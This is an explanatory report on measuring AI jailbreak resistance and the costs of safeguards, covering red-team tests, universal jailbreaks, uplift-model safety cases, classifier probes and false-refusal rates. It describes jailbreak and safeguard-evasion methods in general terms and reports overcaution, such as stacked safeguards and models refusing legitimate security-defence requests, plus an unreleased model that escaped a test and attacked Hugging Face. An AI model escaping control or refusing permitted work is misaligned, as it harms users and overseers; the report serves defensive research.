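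These prices apply only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the attacker's time. An amateur without the software would have to assemble the attacks by hand, though FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching. The true jailbreak counts are probably higher, because in a sample that people had labelled, the automated graders missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks.

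### What "none found" means

FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its method would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The estimate uses a standard statistical rule. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand such draws would succeed. FAR.AI converts that limit into a minimum search cost. The actual cost of using this method could be far higher, and the estimate does not cover other methods.

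The test left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, studies the refusal and adjusts. Timm and colleagues explain that such attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models, but cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission matters a great deal because, in earlier research cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, attacks tailored to each defence beat 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had put the attacks' success rates near zero.

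Two tests of GPT-5.5 gave very different results. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak in any domain. AISI's experts took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it blocked the attacks AISI reported, so FAR.AI's later result may partly reflect those fixes.

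A company can reasonably conclude from a clean result on FAR.AI's test that someone combining well-known tricks will probably fail. This is useful for a consumer product because most attackers are likely to start with those tricks. The result doesn't show that the product would withstand skilled attackers with a few days to spare. FAR.AI treats the test as the basis for a minimum standard, not as a certificate of safety.

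### Hours of expert time

AISI measures resistance by how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 report, AISI compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak and the second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The testers used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to invent a new attack for the second, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer.

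The time needed to jailbreak a single model can vary widely with the type of harmful content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Davies rightly calls time a "pretty rough metric". The 40-fold rise compares just two models, and a single team's time depends on who is on the team and how lucky they are. Testers also improve with practice, so a constant time from one year to the next could hide real progress by the defenders. But unlike FAR.AI's prices, hours of expert work capture the skill and patience of a person who learns from each refusal.

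### Resistance follows investment

AISI found little evidence that more capable models are harder to trick, though they might be expected to recognise better what a user is after. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance in a public jailbreaking competition, and those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that the classifier guarding it cannot. AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

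Companies have put much of that effort into biology. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons even in the two models that did badly, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it found many for both models in the other four domains. When Timm and colleagues sent technical requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's outer safeguards blocked 97% of the biology requests before the model could respond, and Grok's blocked 81%. Both blocked 0% of cyber requests. The number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to none in Grok 4.5, while Grok's other domains stayed about as weak or got weaker.

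Outer filters can't be the whole explanation, because the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 3% of the technical chemistry requests and testers still found no universal jailbreak there. Some subjects are also easier to protect than others. AISI points out that a developer can block a subject more freely when few people have harmless reasons to ask about it, which is truer of pathogen design than of computer security.

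A company choosing a model therefore needs to know how well it resists jailbreaks in the subjects where its own product could do harm. It can't infer this from a high capability score or a strong result on bioweapons. A toymaker could pick one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks and still not know how it talks to children about sex, because the tests didn't cover that. AISI's figure of 10 minutes for "other harmful content" suggests that protection may be weak there. The toymaker would have to run its own tests, in long conversations as well as short ones.

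### One person's work, many people's jailbreak

Every figure so far measures the money or effort needed to find a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has found can take almost none. If a specialist spends $14,000 finding a universal jailbreak, they can recover the money by selling it to 200 people for $70 each. Similarly, if a product takes an expert seven hours to break, a novice working alone will need much longer, but hardly any time if the expert posts the method online.

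Companies patch exact prompts that circulate widely, so an attacker who shares a jailbreak risks losing it. Timm and colleagues expected public prompts to work poorly for this reason, so they mostly wrote new prompts based on the ideas behind public ones. An idea can keep working after a particular wording is patched. Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants it to last has good reason to sell it quietly to a few buyers, which also makes it harder for the company to discover.

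Companies could shorten the time a jailbreak works by making it easy to report and fixing it quickly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, gets mixed results when it reports a jailbreak. The developers listen, but they dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a newer one with 8 billion. The attacks succeeded against the newer model on 15% of one set of requests and 6% of the other, and more computation did not raise the rate much. These rates are low, but attackers prepare on their own computers, where the target company can't monitor them.

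### How good the answers are

An attack success rate usually counts any harmful answer as a success, regardless of its quality. In 2025 there was some reason to think that many of these answers were poor. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured answer quality with harmless questions, because instructions for a bomb are difficult and unsafe to grade. It made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke the models, and checked their answers against the known ones. All eight jailbreaks got past the refusals in mathematics. Some cut accuracy by up to 92%, while others barely reduced it.

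Relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse was already risky, since attackers could choose the ones that did little damage. The risk has since grown. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Anthropic, May 2026) found that the attack that best evaded safeguards reduced Claude Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, one of the smallest losses among the 28 jailbreaks tested and well below their average. The UK AI Security Institute had announced this automated attack in February. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's classifiers 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

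Jailbroken models still lose some performance on harder work. Averaged over the models and jailbreaks, performance fell 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary trial on a task where the model had to act over many steps, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40% on average. But these averages include poor jailbreaks that a serious attacker would discard. AISI's specialists, who look for good ones, report that their universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. A company estimating the harm from a jailbreak of a strong model should assume that the attacker gets close to the model's full ability.

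## Turning an attacker's effort into expected harm

Someone who wants a rude picture is unlikely to put seven hours of expert work into a jailbreak, but someone who wants to start an epidemic might. To judge whether a measured amount of resistance is enough, a company has to estimate how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would keep trying, and how much damage each success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these quantities in an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm a product adds to the harm that would happen anyway. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold.

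The model covers novices, meaning people with little experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one route, such as writing a computer virus.

### From testers' hours to a curve

The procedure starts with a list of harmful requests. Experts on the threat write it by working out what an attacker would need to ask at each stage, and in what proportions. The people who build the safeguards don't see the list, because they might tune the safeguards to it. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the company can use milder ones, but it must then show that its safeguards block both kinds equally well.

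A red team, which attacks the product on the company's behalf, then tries to get the requests answered. Members can reword or split up requests, take them in any order, and use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). Contractors on the team earn a bonus for getting past the product's safeguards and should own no shares in the company, since a shareholder gains if the product passes. The test produces one curve per tester, showing requests answered against time spent.

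Account bans would spoil this test, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test nobody loses an account, but the company tells testers when they would have lost one and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. OpenAI has also tested safeguards in parts, switching some off while AISI probed its protections against biological misuse.

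The company then merges the curves and extends them into a trend. If every request needs its own jailbreak, the time an attacker needs rises steadily with the number of requests. A universal jailbreak takes a long time to find, but each answer after that takes almost none. Frequent patching forces the attacker to start again. In the paper's illustration, the company retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against newly discovered jailbreaks, and experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak might then get only three useful answers from it, provided the company notices the jailbreak.

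### The formulas

The model has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts (per year) | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f_T(t) | Distribution of the time T that attackers spend before they stop | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds if the product doesn't exist | Threat experts |
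| p_pre(t) | The same chance if attackers have the product without safeguards | Threat experts, using tests of what the model can do |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day to the unguarded product | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Total time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards | Red-team curves |

The harm that the guarded product adds, U, is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it:

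U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Each integral multiplies the chance that an attempt of a given length succeeds by the share of attackers who stop at that length, then adds up the results over all lengths. This gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying that by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected harm per year.

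The paper's equation for R_none uses p_pre where its definitions call for p_none, which is almost certainly a slip. As printed, the equation would subtract the harm done with the unguarded product, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the product appear to prevent harm.

The remaining curve, p_post, describes an attacker who faces the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues get it by stretching the curve for the unguarded product:

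p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and can use three a day. With the unguarded product this takes 30 days. If getting those 90 requests past the safeguards takes another 100 days, the attacker reaches on day 130 the chance of success that would otherwise have come on day 30. The safeguards reduce harm only to the extent that attackers give up between those two dates. (Since E(r) varies from one attacker to another, a full calculation averages over its possible values.)

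### An invented example

The following figures are invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would do $500 million of damage. To keep the integral simple, we assume that nobody can succeed before finishing the work and that 5% of those who finish succeed. The average chance of success is then 5% times the share of attackers who finish.

| Situation | Share who persist | Expected harm per year | Harm the product adds |
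|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | $5 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 40% | $100 million | $95 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 5% | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |

For the unguarded assistant, ten attempts times 40% times 5% gives 0.2 successes per year, or one every five years. Safeguards reduce this to one every 40 years, preventing $87.5 million of expected harm per year.

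Now suppose 10,000 people a year attempt something that does $500 of damage, such as getting a shop's chatbot to grant a refund it shouldn't. If the percentages stay the same, the safeguards cut the added harm from $95,000 to $7,500 a year. That is still a 92% reduction, but it saves $87,500 a year instead of $87.5 million. At $1 million a year, the safeguards would be a bargain in the first case and a large loss in the second. You can't tell the two cases apart from a red-team result alone, because E(r) could be the same in both.

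The 92% doesn't depend on a or D, which are hard to estimate, because they cancel out. But a safety case compares the harm itself with a fixed threshold, so a company that underestimates the number of attackers tenfold will also underestimate the harm tenfold.

An error in the baseline can matter even more. If 4% of attackers would persist without any assistant, rather than 2%, the harm that the unguarded assistant adds falls only slightly, from $95 million to $90 million, but the harm that the guarded assistant adds falls by two thirds, from $7.5 million to $2.5 million. Good safeguards bring the risk with the assistant close to the baseline risk, so a small error in either can greatly change the difference between them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure this baseline, which is what motivated people could achieve with ordinary tools such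 as web search. A cautious company should assume a low baseline, since a high one makes its product look safer.

### Where the numbers come from

Experts have made such estimates for biological attacks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% as a baseline and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and adopted measures against jailbreaks, and DNA-synthesis companies had to screen customers and orders.

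By these estimates, the measures would cut the added risk by almost 90%, from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. But the 0.4% figure assumes all the measures at once, so it doesn't show what jailbreak resistance would achieve without DNA screening. Most participants also expected that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Inputs based on expert judgement can therefore be out of date by the time a company uses them.

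Specialists may not be the best people to ask. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared predictions about a randomised trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted better than experts in biosecurity or virology. Forecasters also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. A company that multiplied p(t) by five would get five times the risk. The forecasters' smaller increase makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

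Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formulas. They say that some are false, but think a company can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | Some harms take minutes |
| A fixed number of attempts happens each year, spread evenly | News of a jailbreak may attract people who would not have tried |
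| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks and learn from one another |
| The assistant changes risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | It might also make a successful attack more destructive |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly | They might take a blocked question to another product |
| Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more | Someone who automates cyberattacks could use thousands |

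Some of these failures would make a product look safer than it is. For example, an attacker who takes the blocked questions elsewhere finishes sooner than the model predicts. The company can compensate by using testers who are more skilled than a typical novice and letting them start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker can't always do.

If a company doubles each of five inputs to be cautious and then multiplies them together, its estimate comes out 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that very conservative evaluations would be "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They describe their work as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a decision depends on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That seems right for comparing safeguards or finding the input that matters most, but it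 is harder to accept when a company wants to release and its estimate is just below the threshold.

### How quickly a company has to respond

A product's resistance can drop after release. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the same paper, AISI expects new jailbreaks to appear and more people to look for them once a product is public. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company keep its red team working as long as the product is available. The company also pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the company has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

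To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the worst case. Attackers begin at random times and make slow progress against the safeguards. On a chosen date, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as someone with the unguarded product. Averaged over many runs, the risk climbs after the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold three months later, and levels off at a higher rate.

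The delay exists because people who benefit from a jailbreak still have weeks or months of work to do before they can carry out an attack, and a fix within that time removes the help. The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call their one-month figure arbitrary, so neither is a recommendation. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic for a jailbreak that makes the news.

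The company's month for repairs starts when it identifies the problem, which may be well after attackers find the jailbreak. Because it has three months in total and the repair takes one, it has about two months to notice the problem.

Repairs can also take longer than expected. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares repairs that stop a single attack with repairs that stop a whole family of attacks exploiting the same weakness. Suppose there are N attacks, and the company discovers one at random each time, possibly one it has already fixed. If each repair covers a single attack, fixing all of them takes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) discoveries on average, or about 519 for 100 attacks. If the 100 attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, the average drops to about 29. A family that testers rarely find can still go unrepaired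 for a long time.

When patching can't keep up, a company needs stronger measures. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) lists options ranging from correcting the whole system of safeguards to admitting only users with a verified identity and, finally, cutting off public access. In the simulated case, any of these works if the company does it within the three months.

Repairing a jailbreak can interrupt a long project, but it comes too late for a single abusive image. A person who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs one answer, not 90, and the harm begins when the picture appears. If a jailbreak for an image generator spreads online and 1,000 people a day each use it to make one picture (another invented figure), a company that takes a month to respond allows 30,000 pictures. One that responds within a day still allows 1,000, and the repair doesn't delete them, so if the risk crosses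 the threshold at all, it does so on the first day.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify where a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. For such harms, a company has to rely mainly on safeguards that hold on the first request. It can sometimes limit the damage afterwards, for example by removing a picture before it spreads, but only if it controls the place where people post it. A jailbreak for finding software flaws probably falls between the two cases, since an attacker may need days rather than months to turn a flaw into a break-in.

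### Casual misusers

Most people who would ask for a cruel picture will not spend two weeks trying to get one, so a weak safeguard may be enough to stop them, even if an expert could remove it.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) illustrates this by modelling open-weight releases, where a developer publishes an AI model's parameters for anyone to download. Skilled users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers do so and lose nothing. The safeguards still deter a share δ of *opportunistic* misuse, by people who act only because it is easy. They also reduce the value of defensive work, such as fixing security flaws, by a share f.

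Leaving aside one-time losses that nobody can reverse, a release with safeguards is better for society than one without when

δ × m > f × β × d + b

Here m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse if nothing deters it, β × d is the yearly harm that defenders with an unrestricted model would prevent, and b is any other benefits users lose because of the safeguards. Sophisticated attackers don't appear in the condition because they do the same damage with or without the safeguards. If m is close to zero, the safeguards deter almost nothing and only hinder legitimate users.

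In Commey's main scenario, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%, and open release with safeguards does much better than minimally restricted release. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs and compared these two policies with two more restrictive ones. Open release with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. More importantly, the 62% and 13% are assumptions, so the model can't show that safeguards deter casual misusers. It shows that if they do, they can be useful even though they are removable. There is little direct evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little is known about the effectiveness of safeguards across real-world uses.

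The uplift model gives a reason to expect strong deterrence in a consumer product. Suppose casual misusers try for an average of ten minutes before giving up, and the share still trying falls exponentially over time. A safeguard that takes half an hour to get past would stop about 95% of them. If determined attackers persist for an average of 60 eight-hour days, the same safeguard would stop about one in a thousand. These figures are invented too, but the contrast holds whenever one group gives up after minutes and the other after weeks. Even a product that AISI's specialists can break in ten minutes may stop most casual misusers, who lack the specialists' skill.

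This protection lasts only until someone posts a method that anyone can copy. A company whose misusers are mostly casual can therefore put less effort into resisting weeks of expert attack. It should make sure that plain harmful requests and well-known tricks fail, watch the places where people share jailbreaks, and block new ones within hours.

Some misusers will switch to other tools. Trust-and-safety professionals interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) warned that open-weight models remain a significant risk even as closed ones improve. Running an open-weight model takes some effort, which should put off some casual misusers, but using a free nudifier site takes almost none. A few people who want only one picture are also very determined. A stalker fixated on one person may try for weeks, and a safeguard designed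 for the average misuser will do little to protect the victim.

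## What stronger safeguards cost

A safeguard that holds against a stalker who tries for weeks costs more than one that stops people who give up after ten minutes. The company pays for the computing that checks every request and for the staff who build and test the checks. It may also have to launch the product later. Users lose some privacy if the company stores their conversations to look for misuse, and the safeguard wrongly refuses some of their harmless requests.

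### Computing

The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000.

That was already a large improvement over the prototype that 405 invited attackers had tried to break. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold it. The team reduced refusals by training the classifiers on many more examples of harmless topics and resetting their thresholds, and reduced the computing power they needed by building them from a smaller model. But the 0.38 figure is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

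A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a system that needs less computing. They first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a combined classifier that reads each answer together with its request. An answer that looks harmless alone may look harmful when read with the request. This change more than halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but it took 50% more computing than the separate checks.

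A later design splits the screening into two stages. The first check uses little computing and screens everything, passing anything suspicious to a better classifier that uses more. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm there uses a little extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal.

In the final design, the first check is a probe. A model computes many internal numbers as it writes each token, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. It averages the score over recent tokens so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where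 the final score combined the probe's score and the classifier's in nearly equal parts.

| System | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Combined classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
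| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the combined classifier, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run a model. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious jailbreak, meaning one that got useful answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, and none that got useful answers to all eight.

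The jailbreak rates rest on small counts. Testers found two serious jailbreaks of the combined classifier, compared with about four expected at the old rate, so luck could explain the difference. The evidence is better for the three newer designs taken together, which had eight serious jailbreaks, compared with between 18 and 19 expected at the old rate. These rates also cover only human testers. The automated attack AISI announced the following month got past Anthropic's classifiers on nearly all of its biology requests.

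Anthropic describes the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement. Most of that drop seems to have come before the new design, since the refusal rate with the separate checks had already fallen to 0.073% by the time of the second paper. The new design mainly made the checks cheaper to run and harder to bypass.

Other developers can make similar savings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, cites research in which probes caught risky conversations earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. But a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a toymaker that rents a model over the internet can't build one. It has to rely on the developer's probe or pay for a separate classifier.

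### Staff and delay

People have to write the rules, generate the training examples and try to break the resulting safeguards. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 during the first public test, mostly in rewards for jailbreaks. Salaries probably cost far more. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, which presumably slowed those teams' projects.

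A company can release a model sooner by accepting more false refusals at first. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers got the model sooner, but biologists had to use a weaker one.

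### Privacy

Anthropic stores conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, which helps it find misuse such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can look at conversations that automated systems flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

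The rule affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, but not ordinary consumers, whose conversations it already stored. Banks and hospitals must follow rules about who may see certain information, and many regulated firms found the stronger models difficult to use on these terms, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In response, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the stored conversations would stay in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems search them for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns across conversations without retaining business data and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

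Warning the customer should work well against thieves who use a login stolen from a bank, but less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. Families who buy a talking toy have no security team to receive warnings, so a toymaker that monitors for misuse probably has to store recordings or transcripts of children. Parents may reasonably dislike that more than the occasional bad answer.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

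Suppose a general assistant gets 10 million requests a day and its classifiers refuse 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If ten of the day's requests come from people trying to build a weapon, and the classifiers catch all ten, then the other 4,990 refusals are mistakes and only one refusal in 500 is correct.

The classifiers in this example wrongly refuse only about one harmless request in 2,000. But harmless requests outnumber harmful ones a million to one, so even this low error rate produces far more false blocks than correct ones. For half of its blocks to be correct, the company would have to cut false blocks to ten a day, or one in a million harmless requests.

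Closing an account after a single block would therefore almost always punish an innocent person. Checking every block by hand would also be expensive. At three minutes each, 5,000 blocks would take 250 hours, or a day's work for about 31 people.

Whether one correct block in 500 is acceptable depends on the harm it prevents. If each false refusal costs a user a dollar's worth of time and annoyance, each correct block costs $499. If a request for help with a pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that does $1 billion of damage, blocking it is worth $1,000 on average, so the classifier is worth having. It isn't worth having if a correct block only stops a chatbot from swearing mildly, because preventing that is worth far less than $499.

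Requests for swearing are much more common than requests for pathogens, so more of the blocks would be correct. If 1,000 of the 5,000 blocks were correct, the company would refuse only four harmless requests for each correct block. Even then, the blocking wouldn't be worthwhile, because the person who would see the swearing is usually the one who asked for it.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. At 0.05%, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be refused about once every 100 days. A chemistry student will be refused more often, while someone who only wants help with emails may never be. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their first classifiers' extra refusals were concentrated on questions about chemistry.

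### The safety margin as a dial

A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the company chooses the score at which it blocks. Lowering that threshold widens the safety margin. Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four categories, and the dial works roughly like this:

| Category | Examples | No margin | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
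| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system to test it, writing exploits | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allowed | Some blocked | Many blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allowed | A few blocked by mistake | More blocked by mistake |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders want the same help. With no margin, more of the requests in the top two rows would get through, because the classifier misjudges some of them. A wider margin catches more of these but also blocks more requests from people in the bottom two rows.

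For their first classifiers, Sharma and colleagues decided how many false refusals they would tolerate, then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, false refusals in ordinary conversations of several messages could rise by no more than half a percentage point. This procedure is sensible for other companies too, because it makes them choose a refusal limit openly. A company with more dangerous capabilities to protect can set a higher limit.

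Even with Fable 5's unusually wide margin, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average at launch. (A session can contain many requests, so this isn't comparable with the 0.05% above.) A false alarm is also less disruptive than an outright refusal, because a weaker model answers instead. But this fallback does little for specialists. Anthropic tells people doing security work to expect high rates of switching to the weaker model, and doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology.

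A better classifier allows a narrower margin without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, and in August 2026 it reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, while questions about virology and drug design stayed blocked. The company kept a wide margin for Fable 5's successor, 5.1, because the new model is more capable of cyberattacks. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than the less capable Opus 5.

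### Layers that mostly add refusals

Adding more layers of safeguards can strengthen a product too little to justify the drawbacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model, and attacked each with an automated search for prompts that would get past it. They also sent 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

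| Safeguard | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Instruction that encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Separate classifier | 3% | 26% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

The added instruction made the model refuse nearly five times as many harmless requests and did nothing against this attack. It did help against weaker ones, cutting the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 7% to 3% and that of a single ready-made attack from 32% to 13%. A company worried only about casual misusers might benefit from such an instruction, though refusing 39% of harmless requests is a serious drawback.

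The separate classifier provided almost all the protection. Adding the other six layers made no measurable difference to the attack's success and more than tripled the false refusals. The full stack refused 23 harmless requests that no layer refused alone, because two of the layers change the model's input and together made it more likely to refuse than either did separately. The full stack also refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in a second set.

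Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals than this, since both sets consist of requests that sound dangerous. But refusal rates can differ greatly between one kind of request and another. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set one layer, a probe, to block 1% of general requests, and with it in place 26% of the harmless counterparts went unanswered. A company needs to count refusals in the finished product, using requests like those its own customers make.

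### The defenders' complaint

Strict filters affect people who defend computer systems more than almost anyone else, because their work requires them to discuss attacks. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

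Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls the time lost to such refusals a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers avoid it. Talos reports that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, with its safeguards removed for the exercise. Other attackers can choose an open model that doesn't refuse. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, drew a stronger conclusion, seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said its experience was not an argument against safeguards.

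*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or answered evasively 12.2% of the time. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% for requests about analysing malicious software. For requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", the rate was 2.72 times as high as for those without them.

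Telling the models that the work was authorised made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. The extra refusals are understandable because an attacker can also claim authorisation, so a defender has to prove who they are outside the conversation.

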